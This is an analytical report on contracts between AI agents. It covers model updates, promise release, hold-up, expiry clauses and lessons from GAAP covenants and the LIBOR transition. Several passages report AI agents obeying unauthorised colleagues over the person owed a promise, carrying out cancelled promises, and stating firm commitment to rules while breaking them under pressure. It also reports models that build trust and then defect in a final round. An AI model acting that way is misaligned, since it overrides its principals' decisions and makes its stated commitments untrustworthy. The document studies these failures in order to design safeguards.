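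*Governable Individuals* (2026) ties the identity of a robot that keeps learning to a signed public commitment instead of to the model's weights. However much the robot learns, it can gain authority only through a further signature. The marketplace and the moderation company could separate skills from authority in the same way. An updated agent would automatically take over the duty to remove listings, but it could not change terms or forgive debts until its owner had signed a new authorisation for that version. The authorisation would name one running copy, so that two copies could not give conflicting answers.

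### Who may release a promise?

An agent can also drop an obligation informally because somebody tells it to. For example, a seller or a manager at the moderation company might ask the moderation agent to leave a listing up. Neither of them can cancel the removal, because the agent owes it to the marketplace.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow this rule. In a simulated office chat, an agent promises a colleague (say, Alice) to book a room once an agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request. Only Alice, a person she names, or a person authorised by office policy can release the agent from its promise, regardless of rank. An agent can fail by dropping the promise when someone without that authority cancels, or by booking the room after Alice has cancelled.

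Six models made these errors in different proportions. After the person owed a promise cancelled it directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague told it to, and in 97% when the manager did. It also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, so forgetting explains some of these failures. GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the unauthorised colleague in 83% of runs and the manager in all of them. An owner who replaced the smaller Qwen model with the larger one would therefore see fewer cancelled promises carried out, but more promises dropped that should have been kept.

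When Alice cancelled a promise and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in 67% to 100% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues found that carrying out cancelled promises and accepting unauthorised cancellations need different remedies. One paragraph explaining who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%, but the smaller models still carried out cancelled promises. A ledger in which the agent recorded each promise and its status nearly eliminated that error in four of the five models tested. However, agents given the ledger without the paragraph recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. With both, GPT-6 Luna reached 83% accuracy, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

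That still leaves about one case in six wrong, so the parties should keep the ledger outside both agents and have it accept a release only if the company that is owed has signed it. An agent that misunderstood a chat message could still fail to remove a listing, but it could not erase the penalty.

### Letting the more entrenched agent decide

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest repairing a failed term by having the agent with fewer decided verdicts adopt the other's reading, which needs no negotiation between owners. They call the agent with more verdicts more *entrenched* and treat the number of verdicts as a measure of precedent. In their simulation, recertification cut the certified core to 3.5 terms, and this repair brought it back up to 4.0. They describe the method as a sketch and acknowledge that having one agent defer to the other may not always be desirable.

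In the marketplace, the rule would always favour the moderation company, even though its update caused the disagreement, because its agent judges more listings. That agent judges all 20,000 listings a month and would have 100,000 verdicts on record after five months. The marketplace's agent might have 3,000, from two tests on 1,500 listings each. The moderation agent's reading would therefore prevail, and 20,000 a month in contested penalties would fall to zero.

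The count also includes verdicts from both the old and new versions, as if they were one agent. Nearly all of the 100,000 verdicts came from a version that removed hunting knives, so they are precedents against the new reading. And the rule rewards overconfidence, because an agent that answers yes or no to everything gets more decided verdicts than one that admits when it is unsure.

A fairer rule would start from the verdicts that both owners accepted at signing. A side that wanted to depart from them would have to persuade the other, and any interpretation the agents agreed on would be provisional until both owners approved it.

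### Hold-up: bargaining after the money is spent

A right to reopen the agreement can discourage a party from investing in the relationship. Once one side has spent money on something useful only in that relationship, the other side can use that to demand better terms. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

Suppose the moderation company spends 24,000 at signing to fit its agent to the marketplace's catalogue, and can't reuse that work for other customers. Running the service costs it 6,000 a month, so the monthly fee of 10,000 leaves a margin of 4,000. Over a 12-month agreement, the margin adds up to 48,000, which leaves the company 24,000 ahead after the initial spending.

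Suppose the month-five update lets either party reopen everything, including the fee. The company has earned back 20,000 of its 24,000 outlay. The marketplace offers 6,100 a month for the remaining seven months and threatens to leave otherwise. The company accepts, because a monthly margin of 100 is better than nothing. It ends up with 20,700 in margins, a loss of 3,300. A company that expected this would not fit its agent to the catalogue, or would avoid every update that might reopen the fee, however useful.

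The moderation company could also threaten the marketplace. If switching to another moderator would cost the marketplace 30,000, the company could demand an extra 4,000 a month for seven months, or 28,000 in total, before switching became cheaper.

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle this problem. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Without a contract, the buyer makes a single offer after the seller has spent the money. One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase at 15. If the buyer can purchase only through the option, the buyer will use it only for an adapted product, so the seller adapts and earns 7. If the buyer can instead ignore the option and make a low offer, the option no longer protects the seller.

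Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles. The table compares them with people who played a game with the same structure in Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory experiment.

| Contract | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option that the buyer can renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option with no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |

The renegotiable option helped people even though, under standard theory, it should have made no difference. Hoppe and Schmitz explained this with the economists Hart and Moore's 2008 proposal that a contract sets a *reference point* for what each side feels entitled to. A seller who feels entitled to 15 may reject an offer of 1 out of resentment, and a buyer who expects this will offer more. The AI sellers showed no such resentment when Yao and colleagues made a low offer to 768 of them after the money was spent, and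 all of them accepted.

The games had one round and one take-it-or-leave-it offer, whereas a marketplace that pushed its supplier into a bad deal might regret it at the next renewal. Still, the agents behaved the same way when the researchers removed the sentence saying the deal was a one-off. Owners who leave renegotiation to their agents should not count on the goodwill that protects some deals between people.

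Contract terms must therefore fix in advance what the parties may renegotiate and who makes the offer. When the seller set the price, every AI seller invested without a contract, but none did if the buyer also held an option to buy at 15. The option capped the seller's profit from an adapted product at 7, while an ordinary product could be sold for about 10. A cap on renegotiated fees could discourage investment in the same way.

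Whether an option protects an investment also depends on who benefits from the investment. According to theory that Yao and colleagues cite, an option can protect spending that lowers the supplier's own costs, even if the parties can renegotiate. It may not protect spending that mainly benefits the customer, such as fitting the agent to the catalogue. In the marketplace, the simplest protection is to let an update reopen the definition of "harmful" but not the fee. If the new definition makes the work more expensive, the fee can rise by the documented extra cost.

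### When one side refuses

Under the procedure of Wang and colleagues, a refusal leaves the old terms in force. Deadlines and debts still stand, and the party that refused can accept a revised proposal later. But the old terms contain the word the agents now read differently, so the result depends on whose reading applies in the meantime. The table shows the moderation company's monthly result if its agent keeps removing only what its new version classes as harmful.

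| If the parties cannot agree | Moderation company's monthly result | Who gains from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement ends | 0 | The marketplace, if it can easily replace the company |
| The marketplace agent's reading applies | −16,000 | The marketplace |
| The moderation agent's reading applies | 4,000 | The moderation company |
| The pinned snapshot decides | −11,000 | Neither, if the company follows the snapshot |

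Each figure is the margin of 4,000 minus the penalty, which is 20,000 under the marketplace agent's reading and 15,000 under the snapshot. The snapshot is the fairest starting point for a negotiation. The company can keep its margin by following it, and the marketplace gets roughly the protection it paid for. Neither side can then use the update to get a better deal.

If the snapshot is unavailable, the company could keep the old version of its agent running for this one customer, as long as the developer still offers it. Otherwise the agreement should allow either side to leave after a notice period, with an entry for every outstanding obligation. The notice period should be long enough for the marketplace to find another moderator. During that time, the party that made the update should cover the cost of following the old reading, because it chose when to update.

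### Can an updated agent ratify the old terms?

An agent's consent means little if it no longer applies the terms as it did at signing, and asking whether it accepts them is a poor test of that. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, as an owner would when moving an agent to a new model. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then put it in a workplace scenario, pressured it to break a rule, and had another model judge what it did.

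Every model's stated commitment to the rules was strong or absolute in every run. Under pressure, Gemma 4 followed them in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. The gap between Gemma and GLM was larger than chance would explain, as was the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek, though only barely. Chance could explain the gap between DeepSeek and GLM. The study compared models from different developers, so an ordinary update might have a smaller effect.

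Kang and colleagues also tried telling the agent that its infrastructure had been updated but its identity and values remained the same. This made no significant difference for any of the models. Kang and colleagues note that asking for something more specific, such as the policy an agent recalled for a particular scenario, might have revealed more than a general promise did.

In the marketplace, an updated moderation agent would therefore probably write "I accept the existing definition of harmful" whether or not it still removed hunting knives. For a useful ratification, the new version would instead judge the anchor set and a month of past listings. A program would then give both owners a list of the verdicts that differ from those on record, with the amount of money each one affects.

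The owners can then ratify the old reading, which obliges the moderation company to correct its agent, or sign an amendment that adopts some of the differences. If instructions and examples fail to restore the old verdicts on knives, the new version cannot carry out the old term, even if it has accepted it. The company would then have to use another model for those listings.

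## What does an expiry date protect against, and what does it cost?

Re-ratification after an update depends on someone noticing that an agent's interpretation of the terms may have changed. An expiry date takes effect even if every test has missed the change. It also means that an owner who is unhappy with the terms can let them lapse, rather than having to act to change them as under an open-ended agreement.

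### Variants of the sunset clause

| Variant | Marketplace example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | The agreement ends on 31 December | It ends |
| Automatic renewal | It runs for another year unless a party objects 30 days before the end | It continues |
| Expiry of single terms | The definition of "harmful" lapses every three months, but the fee runs for a year | The rest continues without that term |
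| Expiry tied to a model | It ends when the pinned snapshot retires | It ends on a date the developer chooses |

Automatic renewal protects the parties least, because an owner who has not noticed a change will not object. If single terms can expire, each one needs a fallback. Otherwise, once "harmful" expired, the penalty for "harmful" listings would no longer apply to anything. Ending the agreement when the snapshot that interprets it is retired prevents it from remaining in force without an interpreter. But a snapshot can last more than a year, and the parties' own agents may change several times during that period.

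### Choosing the length of a term

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the two agents' readings diverge at a rate of 0.1 a month, so that the first divergence comes after ten months on average. The chance that a term of T months ends before any divergence is e^(−0.1T), and the expected number of months with different readings is

M = T − (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / 0.1

A 12-month term has a 30% chance of ending before the agents' readings of the agreement diverge, and the expected time spent under diverged readings is 5.0 months. For a three-month term, the expected time is 0.41 months, so four consecutive terms total about 1.6 months but require three more negotiations.

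To compare the costs, suppose each renewal costs both owners 360 in staff time, the same as a review after an update, and each month of divergence costs them 1,000 together in arguments and mistaken removals. Penalties don't count towards this total, because one side receives what the other pays.

| Length of each term | Expected months of divergence in a year | Renewals during the year | Total cost |
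|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.0 | 0 | 5,010 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 1 | 3,340 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 3 | 2,710 |
| 1 month | 0.6 | 11 | 4,540 |

The term with the lowest total cost is roughly √(2N/(λD)), where N is the cost of a renewal, λ is the monthly rate of divergence and D is the monthly cost of divergence. Here that is 2.7 months. If divergence cost four times as much, that term would be half as long.

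Shorter terms end a divergence sooner, but they don't make one less likely. The chance of a year without one is 30% either way.

The model is based on four assumptions: the divergence rate is constant, readings never reconverge on their own, nobody notices a divergence before the term ends, and renewal always restores agreement. The third is too pessimistic for parties who also test their updates, for whom an expiry date is mainly a backup. If tests catch 80% of divergences and the owners fix those at once, the rate of undetected divergences falls to 0.02 a month. A single 12-month term then has only 1.3 expected months of divergence, fewer than four three-month terms without testing, and the optimal term lengthens to about six months.

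If updates follow a schedule, a term's end date matters more than its length. Suppose both developers release updates only at the end of months three, six and nine, and each release has a 26% chance of making the readings diverge, which matches the earlier rate. If terms end on those days and the owners check the new versions before renewing, the expected divergence is zero. If terms end a month before each release, each harmful update causes two months of divergence, and the expected total divergence is again about 1.6 months.

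### End dates in treaties

Governments face a similar choice when they sign agreements about a future they can't predict. Most of the 234 international agreements in a random sample described in Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) have an end date. The parties generally had to choose to include one because, as *(Re)discovering the continent* notes, treaty law presumes that an agreement lasts indefinitely unless it provides otherwise. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* reports end dates in over 80% of the economic agreements in the sample but just over half of the environmental ones.

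Koremenos argues that a limited term suits an agreement if events nobody can foresee or control could shift its benefits, or if the parties will understand how it works only after trying it. Statistical tests on the sample support this. For example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their production to grow. Because the quotas would soon expire, both groups could accept them. Agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation under these temporary agreements lasted more than 20 years.

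A marketplace that doesn't know how the next model will interpret "harmful" might likewise accept a doubtful definition for three months that it would refuse for three years. An expiry date could also shorten the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements with one, though part of that gap may arise because governments put end dates on matters that are easier to settle. Besides uncertainty, existing institutions also influence a treaty's duration, according to *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*.

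### How cooperation unravels before a known end

Some of what the parties want from each other is hard to enforce. The moderation company can take care over doubtful listings or rush them, and the marketplace can report problems promptly or save them up as grounds for a penalty. Each behaves well partly to keep the other's goodwill for later months, and this incentive weakens as a known end date approaches and fewer months remain.

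Game theorists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs for one month, with the company's first.

| | Marketplace cooperates | Marketplace defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more in any single month, whatever the other side does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Suppose both sides know that month 12 is the last. Nothing done in month 12 can affect later dealings, so both defect. In month 11, both know that the other will defect in month 12 whatever happens now, so cooperating earns no reward and both defect then too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier month. If both follow it, each earns 12 over the year instead of the 36 from steady cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a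 formal proof for a related game, in which a donor decides whether to give up something to help someone else.

A random end removes the last month from which the argument starts. Suppose the agreement continues after each month with probability δ, and each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now brings 5 this month and 1 in every later month, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

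3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. An agreement that lasts 12 months on average has a δ of 11/12, well above this threshold. Cooperating is then worth 36 and defecting 16. Mutual defection is still stable as well, so a random end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A random end has two drawbacks. The marketplace needs notice to find another moderator, but with 30 days' notice both sides would know which month is the last. Some terms will also run long. If the end can come at any moment and terms last three months on average, the duration model gives about 2.8 months of divergence a year, compared with 1.6 for fixed three-month terms.

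The prospect of renewal can sustain cooperation, as a random end can. With these payoffs, cooperation can hold through the last month of a T-month term if the chance of renewal is at least 1/(T + 1), which is 25% for a three-month term. Cooperation is most at risk when both sides know that they will not renew, for example because a snapshot is about to retire and they haven't agreed on a successor.

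### Experiments with people

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games with known and random ends in a laboratory experiment with 390 students. Some pairs played exactly four rounds. Others rolled a die after each round and had a 3/4 chance of continuing, which also gives four rounds on average. With the random end, 46% of players cooperated in the first round and 35% in the fourth. With the known end, 35% cooperated in the first round and 11% in the fourth.

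Dal Bó also tested a continuation probability of 0.5 with two sets of payoffs. The threshold for supporting cooperation is about 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of cases with the first set and 19% with the second. People responded to the threshold, but most pairs failed to cooperate even above it.

Experience makes people defect sooner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. The students learned to cooperate until a chosen round and defect after that, and that round slowly moved earlier as they played more games. At the end of the experiment, nearly 90% still cooperated in the first round of the eight-round games with the more favourable payoffs. In the four-round games, cooperation fell quickly after the first round, which is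 a reason to avoid very short terms.

Over a longer period, the unravelling stopped. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier each day for about a week, then its timing stabilized. About 40% of the players never took up defecting first, even though this cost them money, and their presence made cooperating in the early rounds worthwhile for the others.

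### Experiments with language models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models. The table shows the share of cooperative choices.

| Expected rounds | People, random end | People, known end | Models, random end | Models, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

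The models also cooperated more when the end was random, but apparently not because they had calculated the odds. In the first row, the chance of another round was zero in both conditions, yet describing the game in terms of a continuation probability doubled cooperation. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 made no difference. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model cooperated every time in matches that had a 75% chance of ending after each round.

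Models differ most in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games with a known end, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with the 10% to 20% typical of people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the last. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. The stronger models played only against fixed programs, with one trial in each set-up, so the exact figures are uncertain.

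An update can therefore change how an agent behaves near the end of an agreement, as well as how it reads the terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at most 18.5% of cases in any round, so a partner would have had little reason to trust it. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, would have earned a partner's trust and then stopped cooperating on the last day. All these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently. In the hold-up game described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 acted much as a purely self-interested player would.

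Smaller models often fail to look ahead at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model tested cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not defect in the last round when the end was fixed. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that small models switched between cooperating and defecting more erratically than people do. They also found that a reasoning model began defecting later when reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total.

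Instructions can also encourage defection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models wrote strategies for selfish and for cooperative players, and the selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round. Since each owner writes its own agent's instructions, the other side can't rely on those instructions.

Hiding the expiry date from the agents may work better. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the models played 15 rounds without being told the length of the game, and 89% to 95% of their choices were cooperative through the last round. The study had no matching games with a known end, so it doesn't show how much hiding the length contributed.

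A deposit would make the parties less dependent on an agent's disposition. In the payoff table, defecting never gains a party more than 2 in a month. If each side deposits more than that and forfeits it for defecting in the last month, neither gains by defecting then. An outsider must be able to tell whether a party defected, so deposits suit observable duties best. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models and found that one well-designed proposal was often sufficient, especially when the agents could adopt it as a binding contract.

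### Investments that need a long term

The moderation company needs six months of margins to recover the 24,000 it spent on the marketplace's catalogue, but a three-month term guarantees only 12,000. If the relationship can last a year at most, the company can expect to recover its money only if it thinks each renewal at the same fee is at least 54% likely. Each renewal also reopens the hold-up problem.

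Governments seem to value longer commitments when they protect investments abroad. Huikuri (2023) studied the termination clauses of more than 2,500 investment treaties and found that democracies demand longer commitment periods from autocratic partners, whose promises they have more reason to doubt.

In the marketplace, letting individual terms expire meets both needs. If only the definition of "harmful" expires every three months, the company can still count on a full year of fees.

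### Duties that outlive the agreement

Some duties have to continue after the end date. If they all ended with the agreement, the marketplace could avoid the last month's fee of 10,000 by delaying payment past that date, and the company could ignore any listing reported on the last day. The agreement should therefore state which duties survive, for how long, and who interprets them.

Suppose the marketplace can claim penalties for up to 60 days after an agreement ends. The snapshot has to remain available for those 60 days, so an agreement tied to the snapshot's retirement should end 60 days before the snapshot is shut down. The possibility of penalties after the end also gives the company a reason to keep working properly in the agreement's last month.

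Confidentiality is harder because it can last for years. A travel agency's agent that received a family's passport must keep it private long after the trip. At a divergence rate of 0.1 a month, there is only a 9% chance that the reading of "confidential" will stay the same throughout a two-year duty, and there will be no renewal at which to correct it. The parties can reduce the risk by listing the protected files by their hashes instead of describing them. They can also require the agency to delete the files when the agreement ends, which leaves much less to interpret afterwards.

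### Renewal without scrutiny

In the duration model, renewal restores agreement, but in practice owners may renew without checking anything. If each renewal catches only half of the divergences, the expected time spent in divergence over four three-month terms is about 2.9 months instead of 1.6. Two six-month terms with proper checks would have about the same expected divergence as these four poorly checked terms, with two fewer renewals.

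Legislatures have long experience with expiry dates. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) defines temporary statutes as those with a clause that ends their legal authority on a set date, and notes that they make up a significant part of the US Congress's work. Supporters expect the deadline to make lawmakers re-examine the evidence. *Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that these clauses, known as sunset provisions, tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the legislative process.

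More recent evidence from US states is mixed. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that sunsets on government agencies produced the most consistent gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied between states. Sunset laws worked best when renewal required an active decision and lawmakers believed that the law or agency would otherwise lapse. Without a credible threat of lapse and a serious review, the expiry dates became "symbolic deadlines".

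AI agents could make this worse, because they can renew an agreement in seconds with little effort. A renewal should therefore require a comparison of verdicts and approval by both owners, just as ratification after an update does.

The threat to let the agreement lapse must also be believable. Switching moderators is expensive, so the marketplace's owner will probably accept whatever terms are offered the day before the agreement ends. Starting the comparison two months earlier would leave time to correct an agent or find another supplier.

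## What happened to human contracts when the standards they cited changed or ended?

Many business loans run for five years or more, and the accounting rules they cite often change in that time. Lenders and borrowers therefore had to decide what happens to a contract term if its meaning changes before the loan ends. A much larger group of contracts cited LIBOR, an interest rate that was later discontinued.

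### Loans that cite accounting rules

A bank loan usually comes with *covenants*, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debt below 3.5 times its yearly earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender gains more control over the business. Terms like "debt" and "earnings" are often defined by the US accounting rules, known as GAAP. The board that writes these rules issued an average of 16.7 changes a year from 2009 to 2018 (Zhu, 2020, *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency*).

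An accounting standard that took effect for public companies in 2019 required them to record future rent on operating leases, which are ordinary rentals of property and equipment, as a liability. Companies had previously kept these leases off their balance sheets. Suppose a company has debts of 300 million, yearly earnings of 100 million and operating leases worth 80 million. If its loan contract counts all such liabilities as debt, the new standard raises its ratio of debt to earnings from 3.0 to 3.8. The company would then break a covenant that capped the ratio at 3.5, for example, even though its borrowing and earnings had not changed.

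Contracts deal with such changes in three ways. The table gives each one's share of the 5,605 long-term loan facilities that Zhu studied.

| Clause | Rules that apply after a change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Those in force at signing | 26% |
| Floating | The current ones | 10% |
| Frozen on request | The current ones, unless the borrower or the lenders ask to keep the old ones | 64% |

Frozen rules resemble an agreement that names a pinned model snapshot as its interpreter, while floating rules resemble one that names a developer's "latest" alias, under which both parties accept the newest model's interpretation.

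Over time, lenders and borrowers became less willing to accept future changes in accounting rules automatically. Christensen and Nikolaev (2017), in *Contracting on GAAP Changes*, studied 16,655 credit agreements signed by publicly listed US companies between 1994 and 2012. They classified a subsample by hand, used it to build an automated search, and applied the search to the rest. They found a significant trend towards excluding rule changes from covenants. Companies with a more uncertain future were more likely to include the changes, but they also moved away from this faster than others.

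In Zhu's larger sample of 18,923 contracts, clauses that freeze the rules on request replaced the older clauses. The share of contracts with such a clause rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. The 1996 figure comes from only 28 contracts, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but most contracts clearly had the clause by 2017.

Christensen and Nikolaev link the trend to rule-writers' growing focus on relevance to users of accounts and on international harmonisation. Gordon, Wang and Zhao, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, note that the US board doesn't regard private lenders as primary users of its rules, because they can demand information directly from borrowers. An AI developer updating a model for millions of customers is in a similar position. The new version may be better for most of them but still disrupt a particular agreement about "harmful" listings.

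### How a freeze on request works

Zhu reproduces a typical clause from a 2016 loan to Abbott Laboratories. If a rule change affects a covenant, either side can ask to renegotiate. Both must then negotiate in good faith to preserve the covenant's "original intent". Until they agree on an amendment, the old rules apply, and the borrower must supply a reconciliation showing the covenant calculated under both the old and new rules.

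Some clauses require no negotiation. Under a 2010 loan to Signal Peak Energy, if one side asked to keep the old accounting rules, they stayed in force until that side withdrew its request or the parties amended the contract. Under a related clause in European loans, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the parties negotiate changes that preserve the loan's "commercial effect", and if they fail, the borrower has to produce a full set of accounts under the old rules.

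Parties can also agree in advance how to handle a known change. AT&T's October 2016 loan agreement named the coming lease standard and excluded it, more than two years before the standard took effect. Gordon and colleagues found that over 90% of loan contracts did not count operating leases as debt. *Mandatory Accounting Rules and Private Contract Solutions* reports that companies with heavy lease obligations were more likely to renegotiate to add or update a freeze.

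### The cost of two sets of books

Freezing the accounting rules in a loan agreement creates continuing work, because after a change the borrower must publish its accounts under the new rules but calculate its covenants under the old ones. The law firm Reinhart's *Got Leases?* warns that this means keeping two sets of books and reconciling them.

Borrowers pay higher interest to avoid freezing the accounting rules in their loan contracts. Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002), in *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts*, compared interest rates on loans with and without a freeze, controlling for other influences on the rate. Lenders charged 0.71 percentage points less when the contract excluded changes that rule-writers imposed, and 0.84 points less when it excluded changes that the borrower chose. On a loan of 100 million, 0.71 points is 710,000 a year. Avoiding extra bookkeeping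 explains only part of that sum, because borrowers also value the chance that a new rule will help them meet a covenant.

Renegotiation is expensive too. Zhu reports amendment fees of up to 1% of the whole credit line, plus legal costs. When many banks share a loan, even a minor amendment typically needs the consent of lenders holding at least half of the loan, and a material one needs the consent of every lender. A freeze on request avoids some of this work, because if both sides like a new rule, neither makes a request and the rule applies.

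### When the request clause helped

Zhu tested whether the clause made covenants more accurate. Zhu counted a broken covenant as a *false alarm* if the company's shares had beaten the market in that quarter and the one before. To measure *missed warnings*, Zhu counted the months between a collapse in a company's share price and its first broken covenant. Loans with rules frozen on request had fewer false alarms and shorter delays than the others. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), reports the same pattern.

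False alarms were rare (163 in 10,503 observations), and share prices are a rough guide to whether a company can repay. Zhu adjusted for companies and lenders choosing their own clauses, but had no data on who asked for a freeze or when. The advantage in false alarms disappeared during the financial crisis and when the two sides wanted different outcomes. For example, a borrower can ask for a freeze to block a rule that would reveal hidden debts the lender needs to know about.

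Parties to an AI agreement will often disagree in this way, because a reading of "harmful" that increases penalties helps one side and hurts the other. If the marketplace's updated agent recognised a new kind of scam, the moderation company could ask to keep the snapshot's older reading just to avoid the penalties. A duty to negotiate gives the marketplace a way to respond. In Zhu's sample, clauses with that duty reduced missed warnings more than those without it.

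### What contracts assumed about LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow without collateral, based on rates that a panel of banks submitted each day. A borrower's contract might set the interest at "three-month LIBOR plus 2%". By the 2010s, banks made so few of these loans to each other that they based their submissions mostly on judgement, and investigators had found attempts to manipulate the rate. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, which US authorities set up to find a replacement, estimated that some $200 trillion of contracts used the dollar version, about ten times US GDP (ARRC, 2023).

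US authorities had warned as early as 2013 that banks might leave the LIBOR panel. Most users ignored the warning until July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, disclosed how hard the regulator had worked to keep the banks on it. He had an agreement that they would stay until the end of 2021, but he would promise nothing beyond that. The dollar panel closed on 30 June 2023, according to the New York Fed.

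Older contracts often said what to do if LIBOR was unavailable for a day or two, but not if it ended permanently. Under many floating-rate bonds, a calculation agent would first ask several banks for quotes. If too few replied, the bond would keep using the last published LIBOR, so a permanent end to LIBOR would have turned the floating rate into a fixed one. If the last LIBOR was 5.5%, a bond at LIBOR plus 2% would have paid 7.5% until it matured.

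The marketplace's sample manifest has the same flaw, since its default for undecided listings would also apply once the snapshot retired.

### Ordered fallbacks

The committee chose SOFR as the replacement, a rate based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. It also recommended contract wording with a list of fallbacks, each for use only if the one before it was unavailable. For business loans, the order was:

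1. A forward-looking version of SOFR for a set term, plus a fixed adjustment
2. A daily version of SOFR, plus the same adjustment
3. A rate that the borrower and the lenders' agent choose together, unless a majority of lenders object

The adjustment was necessary because SOFR is based on secured loans, which have lower interest rates than the unsecured loans LIBOR was based on. For three-month LIBOR, the adjustment was about 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over five years. A borrower whose contract set the rate at LIBOR plus 2% would therefore pay 7.26% when SOFR was 5%.

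The parties also had to decide when to move down the list. Under the standard wording for derivatives, contracts stopped using LIBOR if a regulator found that it no longer represented its market, even if someone still published it. Agreements between AI agents need a similar trigger for when a host alters a model but keeps offering it under the same name.

### One signature for many contracts

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives, had a harder task with existing contracts. In October 2020, it opened a protocol that let companies amend them all at once. Members and non-members could both sign it, and an investment manager could sign for its clients (ISDA, 2020). As ISDA had said before the launch, the protocol was voluntary and changed only contracts between two companies that had both signed.

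The protocol let parties that had signed it amend their contracts with each other without negotiating each one separately, which saved a great deal of work. Over 4,800 parties had signed shortly before it took effect in January 2021, according to a legal notice on JD Supra. They form about 11.5 million possible pairs, though most pairs had no contract with each other.

A shared amendment is useful only if others sign it, so each company had a reason to wait. ISDA anticipated this and invited companies to sign in escrow before the launch, so that the market would see a substantial list of names on the first day. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, a company that signed could not choose which kinds of product to include, although any two companies could agree privately to exclude particular trades.

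The protocol did not cover every contract. In 2023, companies with riskier business loans were still moving them off LIBOR through many separate amendments, according to a record of the ARRC's last meeting.

### The statute and the synthetic rate

Some contracts had no usable fallback and were hard to amend because they had too many owners. Every holder of a bond, for example, might have to consent. Congress addressed these contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. If a contract under US law named neither a replacement rate nor a person to choose one, a SOFR-based rate selected by the Federal Reserve automatically replaced LIBOR. The Act also removed fallbacks that relied on polling banks or on an old value of LIBOR. It did not change contracts with a clear alternative, such as a bank's prime rate, and it protected people who used the official replacement from lawsuits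 over that choice.

Contracts under other countries' laws got extra time. Britain's regulator required LIBOR's administrator to publish a *synthetic* dollar LIBOR, calculated as SOFR plus the fixed adjustment, until the end of September 2024. This rate kept the old name so that old contracts would still work, but it no longer came from a panel of banks, and companies could not use it in new contracts.

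Even with this help, the transition took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work, according to ARRC. More than 400 companies and other organisations joined its working groups.

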